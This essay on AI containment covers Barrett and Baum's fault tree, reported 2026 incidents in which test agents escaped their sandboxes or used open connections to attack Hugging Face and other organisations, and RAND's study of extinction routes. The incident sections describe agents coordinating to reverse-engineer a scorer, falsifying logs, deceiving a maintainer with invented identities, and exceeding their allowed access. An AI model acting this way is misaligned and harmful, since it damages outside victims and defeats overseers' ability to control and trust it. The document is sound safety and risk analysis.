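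The severity of the trade-off depends on whether people can check the machine's answers. A mathematical proof may be very hard to find, but if the machine writes it in a formal language, an ordinary program can verify it line by line. People can't check advice on running an economy this way, and by the time they see the results, it's too late to reject the advice. An owner would therefore lose the least by boxing a machine that did mathematics and the most by boxing one that gave strategic advice, so the owner with the most to gain from strategy would also have the strongest reason to loosen the box.

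### Six things that must go wrong

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power plant safety use fault trees to trace how smaller failures combine into a disaster. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, analysts use them to find the critical combinations of failures and estimate their probability. The disaster is at the top of the tree, and its possible causes are on branches below. Causes joined by an AND gate must all be present to produce the event above them, while any one is enough if they are joined by an OR gate.

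Barrett and Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, drew such a tree for one kind of disaster. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, it produces successively more intelligent versions until one is a superintelligence, and that machine takes control of the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Self-improvement of this kind can produce a superintelligence.
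2. People create a suitable seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Conditions 1 to 3 give the AI what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Conditions 4 to 6 make it use that advantage to cause a catastrophe. AND gates join all six conditions, so preventing any one of them prevents this particular disaster. Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that human loss of control over the future isn't a catastrophe in itself.

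In the fault tree, containment means anything that stops an AI from gaining the decisive advantage, including limits on self-improvement and other AIs that restrain the dangerous one. Confinement is a narrower category that covers only restrictions built into the AI system, such as a metal box around the hardware or code that stops it from moving objects. Barrett and Baum count the monitors that display an AI's messages as part of the AI system, so they, too, treat a screen of text as a connection to the outside.

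Below the containment node, the tree divides into the failure of limits on self-improvement and the failure to contain the resulting superintelligence. The second can happen because the developers used no containment or because the machine escaped. The escape methods Barrett and Baum list include persuasion, overlooked channels, and a trick from Bostrom's book in which the machine pretends to malfunction so that somebody switches off the safeguards. In 2026, far less capable AI agents got out of their test environments.

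The text is inconsistent about how these two failures combine. It first joins them with "or", then explains that the AI must become superintelligent *and* escape containment. Only "and" fits the definition, because an AI that never becomes superintelligent poses no danger of this kind, and neither does a superintelligence that stays contained. The choice between an "and" gate and an "or" gate greatly affects the value of better containment, as the numbers below show.

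### Putting numbers on a disagreement

Barrett and Baum left the probabilities blank. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, filled some of them in to compare Bostrom with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had criticised his book. They call the six probabilities P1 to P6 and multiply them:

P = P1 × P2 × P3 × P4 × P5 × P6

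P3 is the probability that containment fails. One sentence in the paper defines it as the probability that containment succeeds, but the calculation makes sense only with failure. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the conditions are independent, or if each probability already takes the earlier conditions into account.

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people would notice a dangerous AI in time. Bostrom fears a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well until it is strong enough to strike. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to reveal them before then, because a machine less intelligent than the people watching it would find it hard to keep deceiving them. Baum and colleagues named this early exposure the "sordid stumble". Bostrom also expects more difficulty than Goertzel does in giving an AI human values. He thinks an AI would protect whatever goals it has,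 while Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on similar values.

Baum and colleagues turned these positions into numbers themselves, setting P1, P2 and P6 to 1 for convenience. The ratios are simple division.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Ratio | Weight on Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| P4: people fail to make goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.3 |
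| P5: AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | about 5 | |

The last column shows the weight Baum and colleagues gave Bostrom's view on each point, with the rest going to Goertzel's. For containment, the weighted average is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the overall chance of catastrophe comes to about 0.25. They gave Bostrom so little weight on containment partly because the AIs of 2017 could learn to recognize faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people by lying. That argument is much weaker now, but siding entirely with Bostrom on containment would raise the overall chance only from 0.25 to 0.30.

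Most of the fivefold disagreement is therefore about the AI's goals. Baum and colleagues chose to make the gap on containment small, since noticing bad values is only one part of containment, and they did not estimate how far the two men differ on the other parts. They warn that their estimates took little effort and could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They suspect 0.25 is too high, mainly because it is not certain that anyone will build a seed AI.

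### How much the containment node matters

Another set of numbers, **all invented**, illustrates what a better box could achieve. If P1 is 0.8, P2 0.5, P3 0.6, P4 0.5, P5 0.9 and P6 0.9, the chance of catastrophe is 9.7%. The table changes P3, and the last row also changes P4.

| Containment | P3 | P4 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 16.2% |
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.5 | 9.7% |
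| Half as likely to fail | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.9% |
| A tenth as likely to fail | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Slightly stronger, but the AI learns human values less well | 0.5 | 0.65 | 10.5% |

Halving P3 halves the total, but so would halving any of the other five probabilities. Containment therefore has no special importance in the tree, and a funder would want to know which probability is cheapest to halve. The tree does show that an imperfect box can be very valuable, which readers may miss if they take "cannot be contained" to mean that containment is useless.

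The last row illustrates a problem that Baum and colleagues raise. An AI might learn human values by observing and working with people, and strong confinement would limit both. Bostrom favoured a single international project whose scientists would be physically isolated, with one vetted channel to the outside. Goertzel argued that more contact with human minds would make an AI less likely to go wrong. In the invented example, cutting P3 from 0.6 to 0.5 helps only if P4 stays below 0.6. Baum and colleagues suggest putting a large record of human decisions and ethical reflection inside the box, which might keep P4 down, although nobody knows by how much.

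The AND and OR readings of the containment node also give very different results. Suppose limits on self-improvement have a 0.75 chance of failing and the box has an independent 0.8 chance. Under AND, P3 is the product, 0.6, and halving the box's chance of failure halves the total risk to 4.9%. Under OR, P3 is 0.95, and halving the box's chance of failure lowers the total risk by only about a tenth, from 15.4% to 13.8%.

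More careful estimates would be hard to get. In a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, Barrett and Baum (2017) point out that large parts of such a tree lack data, so analysts must rely on experts, whose forecasts about AI have often been substantially wrong. They also caution that averaging estimates from experts who start from different assumptions can hide the disagreement. That caution applies to the 0.25, which is a compromise between two accounts of how an AI would behave. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly warns that analyses of paths to AI catastrophe are difficult to use directly for setting priorities.

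The tree also leaves out disasters that happen even when containment works. Nielsen's obedient machine makes its users more dangerous by answering their questions. It never takes control of anything, so lowering P3 would not reduce that danger.

The fault tree has no separate node for cars, drones and robots. A badly secured fleet could raise P3 by making it easier for an escaped AI to gain the decisive advantage. If P3 rose from 0.6 to 0.7 in the invented example, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 9.7% to 11.3%. Securing the fleet would then lower the risk from a superintelligence by 1.6 percentage points, in addition to any protection it gave against criminals. An attack by criminals would need a separate tree, with stolen credentials, faulty updates and dishonest employees under an OR gate, where blocking one route leaves the others open.

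## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Barrett and Baum's fault tree has a branch for a machine that escapes, but Baum and colleagues could only guess how likely containment was to fail. Some evidence came in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) had acted against outside people or organisations during tests. In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the three companies' incidents as the first publicly confirmed cases of leading models autonomously launching unauthorised attacks on real people and companies.

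The incidents differ as evidence about confinement. OpenAI had tried to seal its agents in, but they got out. Anthropic and Meta thought their agents were offline, but somebody had left the connection open. The British institute deliberately gave its agents internet access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards in its public products because it wanted to find out the most the models could do.

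The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and almost all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

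The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with tests like ExploitGym. The agents then spent most of another week attacking OpenAI and gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

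Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", and that stealing answers was a lesser aim. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for reference solutions. The attack gained them nothing either way, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag.

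The evidence on motive comes from chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on the seven questions with the investigators and could remove confidential material. It did not pay the investigators, and they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

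Impossible tasks seem to have led to the incident. Before it, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined in. These agents were not representative of all the agents, because an agent usually found the board only after it had started looking for a way to cheat. Some refused, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. Another had doubts about damaging a real company's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

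### A connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs such tests, had left Claude online, so it did not have to defeat any barrier to leave the test environment.

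The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in all four that the system was real, and never stopped for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar on the machines gave the year as 2026.
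- A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may behave better. The evidence for this is weak, because there was only one incident per model, each in a different test.

In early August, Meta said one of its models had also gained internet access through a mistake by Irregular and broken into an outside service. The model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, entered and altered the victim's internal systems, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) named OpenAI as another developer whose models had compromised outsiders in Irregular's tests.

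The accidents at the three companies appear to be connected. Irregular, the tester, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the later disclosures stem from the same issue, in a single test scenario, that a customer first made public on 30 July. Several developers had used this faulty test, so counting each announcement as new evidence would overstate how often such mistakes happen. Irregular also says that the real company lacked several common security practices and was easy for most leading models to exploit, but it draws no conclusion about how capable those models are.

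Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it did not find them until late July. The two victims it had been able to contact by then had not detected anything.

### Internet access given on purpose

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. It gave the agents open internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, which took place in 10 of the runs.

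Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. By subtraction, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. The remaining five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and other material for any agent working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

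In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The attempt failed because the maintainer was careful and still refused. Among the incidents in the 2026 reports, this is the closest parallel to the human accomplices in Bostrom's plague story. AISI found no resulting harm but judged that it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

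AISI stresses that the agents stayed inside the virtual machines that separated them from its other systems, and that none tried to break out. Its staff shut everything down within an hour of the first alarm, but the activity had already been going on for about three days.

### How the rates bear on confinement

| Case | Connection to the internet | Agents or runs | Acted against outsiders | Share |
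|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Closed by design, opened by the agents | Tens of thousands of agents | About 700 | A few per cent at most |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | 141,006 runs | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI | Open on purpose | 122 runs | 10 | About 1 in 12 |

The last column can't be used to rank models or developers. All of AISI's runs had an open connection. Anthropic does not say how many of its 141,006 runs had one, so the rate among connected runs could be far higher than 1 in 23,500. Irregular's own estimate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations has the same weakness. The OpenAI figure counts agents that had recruited and encouraged one another.

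AISI gave its agents an open connection, so its runs show only how often an agent that has one uses it against outsiders. The Anthropic and Meta cases also show that competent organisations can leave a connection open for months without knowing it. Both findings are useful for designing a confined environment, but neither shows whether an environment with no open connection would contain an agent.

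Agents trying to get past OpenAI's isolation succeeded more than once. They had reached the internet by 26 May. In early July, OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service they had exploited, but by 8 July they had got out again. These were ordinary security failures, unrelated to the undecidability on which Alfonseca and colleagues based their proof.

In Barrett and Baum's terms, the agents defeated confinement but not containment, because they were nowhere near a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. OpenAI ended the episode by shutting down the test runs and locking away the research model. The incident is therefore evidence about one branch below the containment node and does not justify raising the probability of the whole node, P3, to 1.

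### Pauses, and what came out in the autumn

OpenAI had warnings before its security alarm went off on 19 July. An agent left the first known note for other agents 68 days earlier, on 12 May, and one of the company's teams saw signs of both the message board and the internet access later that month. The managers who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume.

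OpenAI therefore had what Sotos calls a "vulnerability window", about two months long, and did not use it.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also began requiring automated monitoring of chains of thought whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

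OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the estimate is probably optimistic because OpenAI had improved its monitors with knowledge of the incident. In a separate test, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. This suggests that much of the danger came from testing the models without those protections.

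Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. AISI stopped the related tests and temporarily cut its staff's access to the most capable models. AISI now requires a specific justification for giving agents internet access, and is building monitoring that can block an action during a test. Irregular disabled the faulty scenario and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

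California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says the company admitted to having "lost control of its autonomous AI agents over 80 times during testing". IBTimes UK, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI had made only 27 such incidents public. No court has tested the larger figure, which is not a count of successful attacks. It probably includes many incidents in which OpenAI could stop the agent as soon as it noticed the problem, which would not be a loss of control in the strict sense. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

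Monitoring can make up for a weak barrier only if someone acts on the alerts. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly got out and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically and continued for another two hours before reviewers stepped in. If the alert counted as severe, the response took about four times as long as the company's own rule allows.

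California and OpenAI also disagree about who noticed the July attack. The state's Attorney General writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI wrote in August that its own alarm detected the attack and that it notified Hugging Face. If the state is right, OpenAI's defences failed at detection as well as at isolation.

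By November, some people were ready to blame technical failures on escaped AI. After failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator that month, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible. Investigators and the companies traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

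### Many agents and no robots

The agents in these cases were far from superintelligent. Hundreds of them spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. They got in each other's way, and one of them took the correct date as evidence that the world around it was fake. Still, some of OpenAI's agents found previously unknown security flaws, and Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Escaping took a lot of persistence and many copies, but it did not require an agent that was better than its keepers at everything.

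The Hugging Face attack looks more like a case of many networked machines sharing a flaw than of one confined system escaping. Nearly all the attackers were copies of the same model, with the same tendency to keep going when a task was impossible, and they had all come up against the same set of unsolved tasks. Through the message board, one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others within hours. A safety test on one isolated copy would have missed much of this.

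Although people have hijacked robots over networks, the agents in this attack used no physical effectors. They used only text, code, accounts and stolen credentials, which were enough to reach companies and private individuals. Ordinary commercial obstacles caused some delay. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, and it failed to raise the money for one. It eventually found a free email provider it could use. Sotos recommends adding this kind of friction to effectors.

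The damage was also far smaller than in either catastrophe. The victims lost credentials and some data and had to clean up their systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a historic disaster, but civilisation would survive it. The 2026 cases suggest that escape is more likely than it seemed, but they are little evidence that an escape would end in extinction.

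### Would a better box have held?

An engineer of high-security systems could fairly object that none of this tested proper confinement. Developers had connected the agents to the tools they needed for their work, switched off safeguards to measure their full ability, and in some cases forgotten to close the connection. A machine that people really feared would run on separate hardware with no route to the internet. Anthropic makes a similar point in its own defence when it calls its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. California's lawyers, who are not defending any developer, also reject the description of the systems as "rogue" and blame a "flawed and exploitable testing environment".

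The objection is right for the cases involving Irregular and for AISI's. It is weaker against OpenAI, which had tested and validated its isolation beforehand. OpenAI's agents got out through a service that let them install software and needed an internet connection to fetch it. A stricter design would have left out this service and made the agents less useful. Irregular likewise defends controlled internet access as sometimes critical to a realistic test. Vinge expected the same pressures to defeat confinement, though he had a much more powerful system in mind.

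P3 could therefore mean either the chance that the best available box fails or the chance that the box a developer actually uses fails, with a deadline approaching and customers waiting. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations. The 2026 incidents are poor evidence about the first chance but fairly strong evidence about the second, and they point to cheap repairs. A funder who wanted to lower P3 within a year or two would probably get more from paying people to check connections, watch the logs and stop a run when the alarm sounds than from research into a better box.

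## RAND's study of whether AI could cause extinction

An AI that escaped confinement would still need a way to kill everyone. In 2025, the year before the escapes at OpenAI, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether one exists. They concluded that an AI would find it very hard to cause human extinction, but that nobody can rule it out. They also listed four capabilities the AI would need, two of which a confined AI could have. The other two depend on access to the physical world. The study doesn't compare a confined superintelligence with a fleet of machines, but its list helps show what each scenario lacks.

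### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted that forecasts of extinction, which often put the chance at 0 to 10% by 2100, were much use for policy. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

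One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove much less, since three people examined three routes and an AI might use a fourth. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a scenario that only might work isn't enough. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study at length, but Vermeer describes an analysis of physical limits, not a wargame.

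The RAND team counted only the death of every human being, a much stricter standard than most other writers use. Sotos, for example, required only a profound loss of technology. Under RAND's standard, a war that destroyed every city but left a few thousand farmers alive would not qualify.

### Nuclear war, pathogens and greenhouse gases

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI could launch them all, Vermeer writes, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the blasts to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

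The study gives a second reason for optimism, which could disappear sooner. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press story, the RAND team wrote that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of strict safeguards in the command systems. That could change if a government gave AI models a role in launch decisions, or if an AI gained access without permission. At a 2024 RAND panel covered by The Debrief, a speaker named Geist said that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might.

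The team found it harder to rule out extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, a plague would have to spare one person in two million instead of one in ten thousand. The team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too. The study leaves open whether pathogens are a likely extinction risk.

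The climate route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave people somewhere to live, even if only near the poles. But industry can make far stronger greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An industry on that scale would be hard to hide from international monitoring. The study calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it's unclear what part AI would play. If people could do it without AI, the route raises the absolute risk of extinction but is weak evidence about how much risk AI adds.

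The team considered each route mostly on its own. They acknowledge that an attacker could combine several, so that no single route would have to come so close to killing everyone. They also note that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points make the figure of 800,000 survivors less reassuring.

During the alarm over AI in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) used the study to argue that the danger lies with people. It reports that the researchers could not rule out extinction but thought they probably should. That goes further toward dismissing the risk than Vermeer did in Scientific American, where he wrote that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone one day. The column also quotes him calling predictions of extinction "prophecies", because each one depends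 on assumptions that nobody can test.

### Which scenario supplies the four capabilities

Vermeer says an AI lacking any one of the four capabilities would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that has them all, perhaps without meaning to.

| Capability | Could a confined system have it? | Would a world full of networked machines supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction as an aim | Yes | No |
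| Control of key physical systems | Only through people | In part |
| Ability to persuade or deceive people | Yes | No, though connections make hiding easier |
| Survival without human maintenance | No | Only if the machines can do the maintenance |

Confinement limits what an AI can do, but neither confinement nor more robots in the streets would change its goals. Vermeer says that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue instead, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor explicit intent to harm.

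Part of this disagreement is about words. An AI with some other goal might decide to kill everyone because people could switch it off. Extinction would then be an intermediate aim, which is all that RAND's scenarios require. In a real accident, people would die as a side effect of something that no human or machine had planned as an attack. RAND's three routes are unlikely to cause extinction by accident, since each takes long and deliberate effort, but the study can't exclude accidents by other routes. The aim of extinction can also come from people, as in Nielsen's example of Aum Shinrikyo.

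A properly confined AI has no control of key physical systems and could get it only if people acted for it or connected it. Networked machines would help an AI more, but most of them don't control the kinds of systems Vermeer gives as examples, which are the means to launch nuclear weapons and the infrastructure for making chemicals. RAND has warned separately that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from embodying AI-enabled adversaries, but a hijacked delivery robot can't launch a missile. Robots would matter more for the pathogen route, where, according to the study, an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to do the physical work. A few thousand robots that could do laboratory work would therefore bring an AI closer to controlling the systems it needs than a million cars would.

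Unlike the other three, this capability depends on the owners of the physical systems as well as on the AI, because the owners may hand over control. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war. If a government put an AI into its nuclear command, the AI would not need to break in.

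**Persuasion and deception.** A confined AI that answers questions can start persuading people. The study distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that convince leaders an enemy is about to strike, from "hard" disinformation, such as falsified technical signals. Soft disinformation needs only words, but hard disinformation usually requires access to sensors or to the networks that carry their readings, so effective confinement would prevent much of the hard kind.

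Persuasion might make up for a lack of physical control. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines a much smarter AI tricking somebody into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares such work to building Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece collapses the whole model. Even if people are easy to fool, Xing's objection suggests that the AI would need to deceive a skilled person with a working laboratory, and keep deceiving them through many failed attempts.

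The AI would also have to keep the plot hidden. This is harder than finding accomplices, because the AI can approach thousands of people and choose the most gullible, but it has to deceive even the most alert person who comes across the plot. In AISI's tests, a single careful maintainer kept out an agent's malicious code. In the climate scenario, the AI would have to hide its purpose, a large amount of manufacturing and the effects on the atmosphere.

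**Survival without human maintenance.** A confined AI depends on people about as much as a machine can, since its keepers supply its electricity. The study argues that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". *Why They Disagree* (2025), a paper on why people's opinions about AI risk differ, records the further argument that an AI still relying on human infrastructure would stop running when civilisation collapsed, and that some people would outlive it. Control of cars and delivery drones wouldn't end that reliance, because they can't repair a power station. Researchers disagree about whether better robots could, and about whether an AI would need robots at all.

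The study's account of the climate route suggests that the fourth capability, surviving without people, isn't always necessary. The Sociable reports that the minimum requirements for this route are large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction. The gases would last for centuries, so if an AI finished making them before society broke down, the warming would continue even after the last data centre shut down. Vermeer's claim that all four capabilities are essential therefore fits pathogens better than gases. Dependence on people would also deter an AI only if it cared about its own survival.

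Neither scenario supplies all four capabilities by itself. The confined machine could have the motive and the persuasiveness but would lack physical control and independence, some of which the fleet might provide. Judged by RAND's list, then, a connected AI in a world with many capable machines is the most dangerous of the four combinations of connection and machine count.

### If loss of control comes first

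A month after the study, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which argues that the team had measured the wrong thing. Conquerors usually show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless, rather than killing everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI might likewise take control after killing relatively few people, or by manipulating the media so that nobody resisted, or by stealing money and hiring workers. Once in control, it could bring about extinction by any method, over any length of time.

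The Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks. The 0.01% figure includes only the deaths from one raid, not the force of the invading army. German troops had invaded four days earlier, and the Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could bomb more cities and occupy the country. An AI that wanted to rule by threat would need comparable force, so it would still need RAND's second capability. The Observatory's argument also requires control to be permanent, but the occupation ended after five years, with help from foreign armies. A conqueror of the whole world would face no foreign armies, but the example doesn't show that its control would be permanent.

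The reply still answers part of the study. The hardest obstacles RAND identified were reaching isolated communities and keeping the plan secret. An AI that already ruled the world could search for those communities for centuries and would not need to hide. It could make people maintain its power stations in the meantime, though it would need something to replace them before the last of them died. But it would still need a reason to kill them. Loss of control would therefore make extinction much easier to carry out, but not inevitable.

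Elsewhere the Observatory addresses a broader question than RAND's. It calls loss of control "the most important existential AI threat model", whereas RAND set out to study only human extinction. The broader usage is common. At the 2024 RAND panel, Boudreaux said that people could also lose what matters by no longer engaging in meaningful human activity. A survey question for AI researchers, quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), covers extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single item. Anyone who regards permanent rule by a machine as about as bad as extinction can reasonably find RAND's question too narrow, but an answer to a broader question can't show that RAND's answer was wrong.

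A reader commenting on the reply similarly complained that it "moves the goalpost". This reader argued that losing control of an AI doesn't make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. Someone defending the Observatory answered that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill the other, as past genocides show. Those genocides are good evidence that control makes mass killing easier, but they provide no evidence about how the last people would die, because the killers were also people and most of them survived.

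The Observatory objected that nothing would restrict a superintelligence to RAND's three routes, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves. In the comments, a reader replied that even such a machine would have limited tools, and that a critic should name a strategy the study had missed. This is a fair request, but few people in the field have tried to meet it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper on how to model such dangers, says that discussions of sudden loss of control tend to pay less attention to concrete scenarios and risk models.

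The Observatory's claim that loss of control would take far less than extinction is plausible, but nobody has measured how much less. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report for 2026 judged that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing it. Axios says they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Two of RAND's four capabilities, deception and physical access, are also on that list.

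The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could neither prove nor disprove it. Vermeer says much the same about forecasts of extinction. They disagree about who bears the burden of proof. RAND's team asks for a workable scenario before it treats AI as an extinction threat, while the Observatory wants a reason to believe that a superintelligence could not find one. Since neither side can test its position, a funder might prefer measures worth funding whichever side is right.

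### Guarding the physical systems

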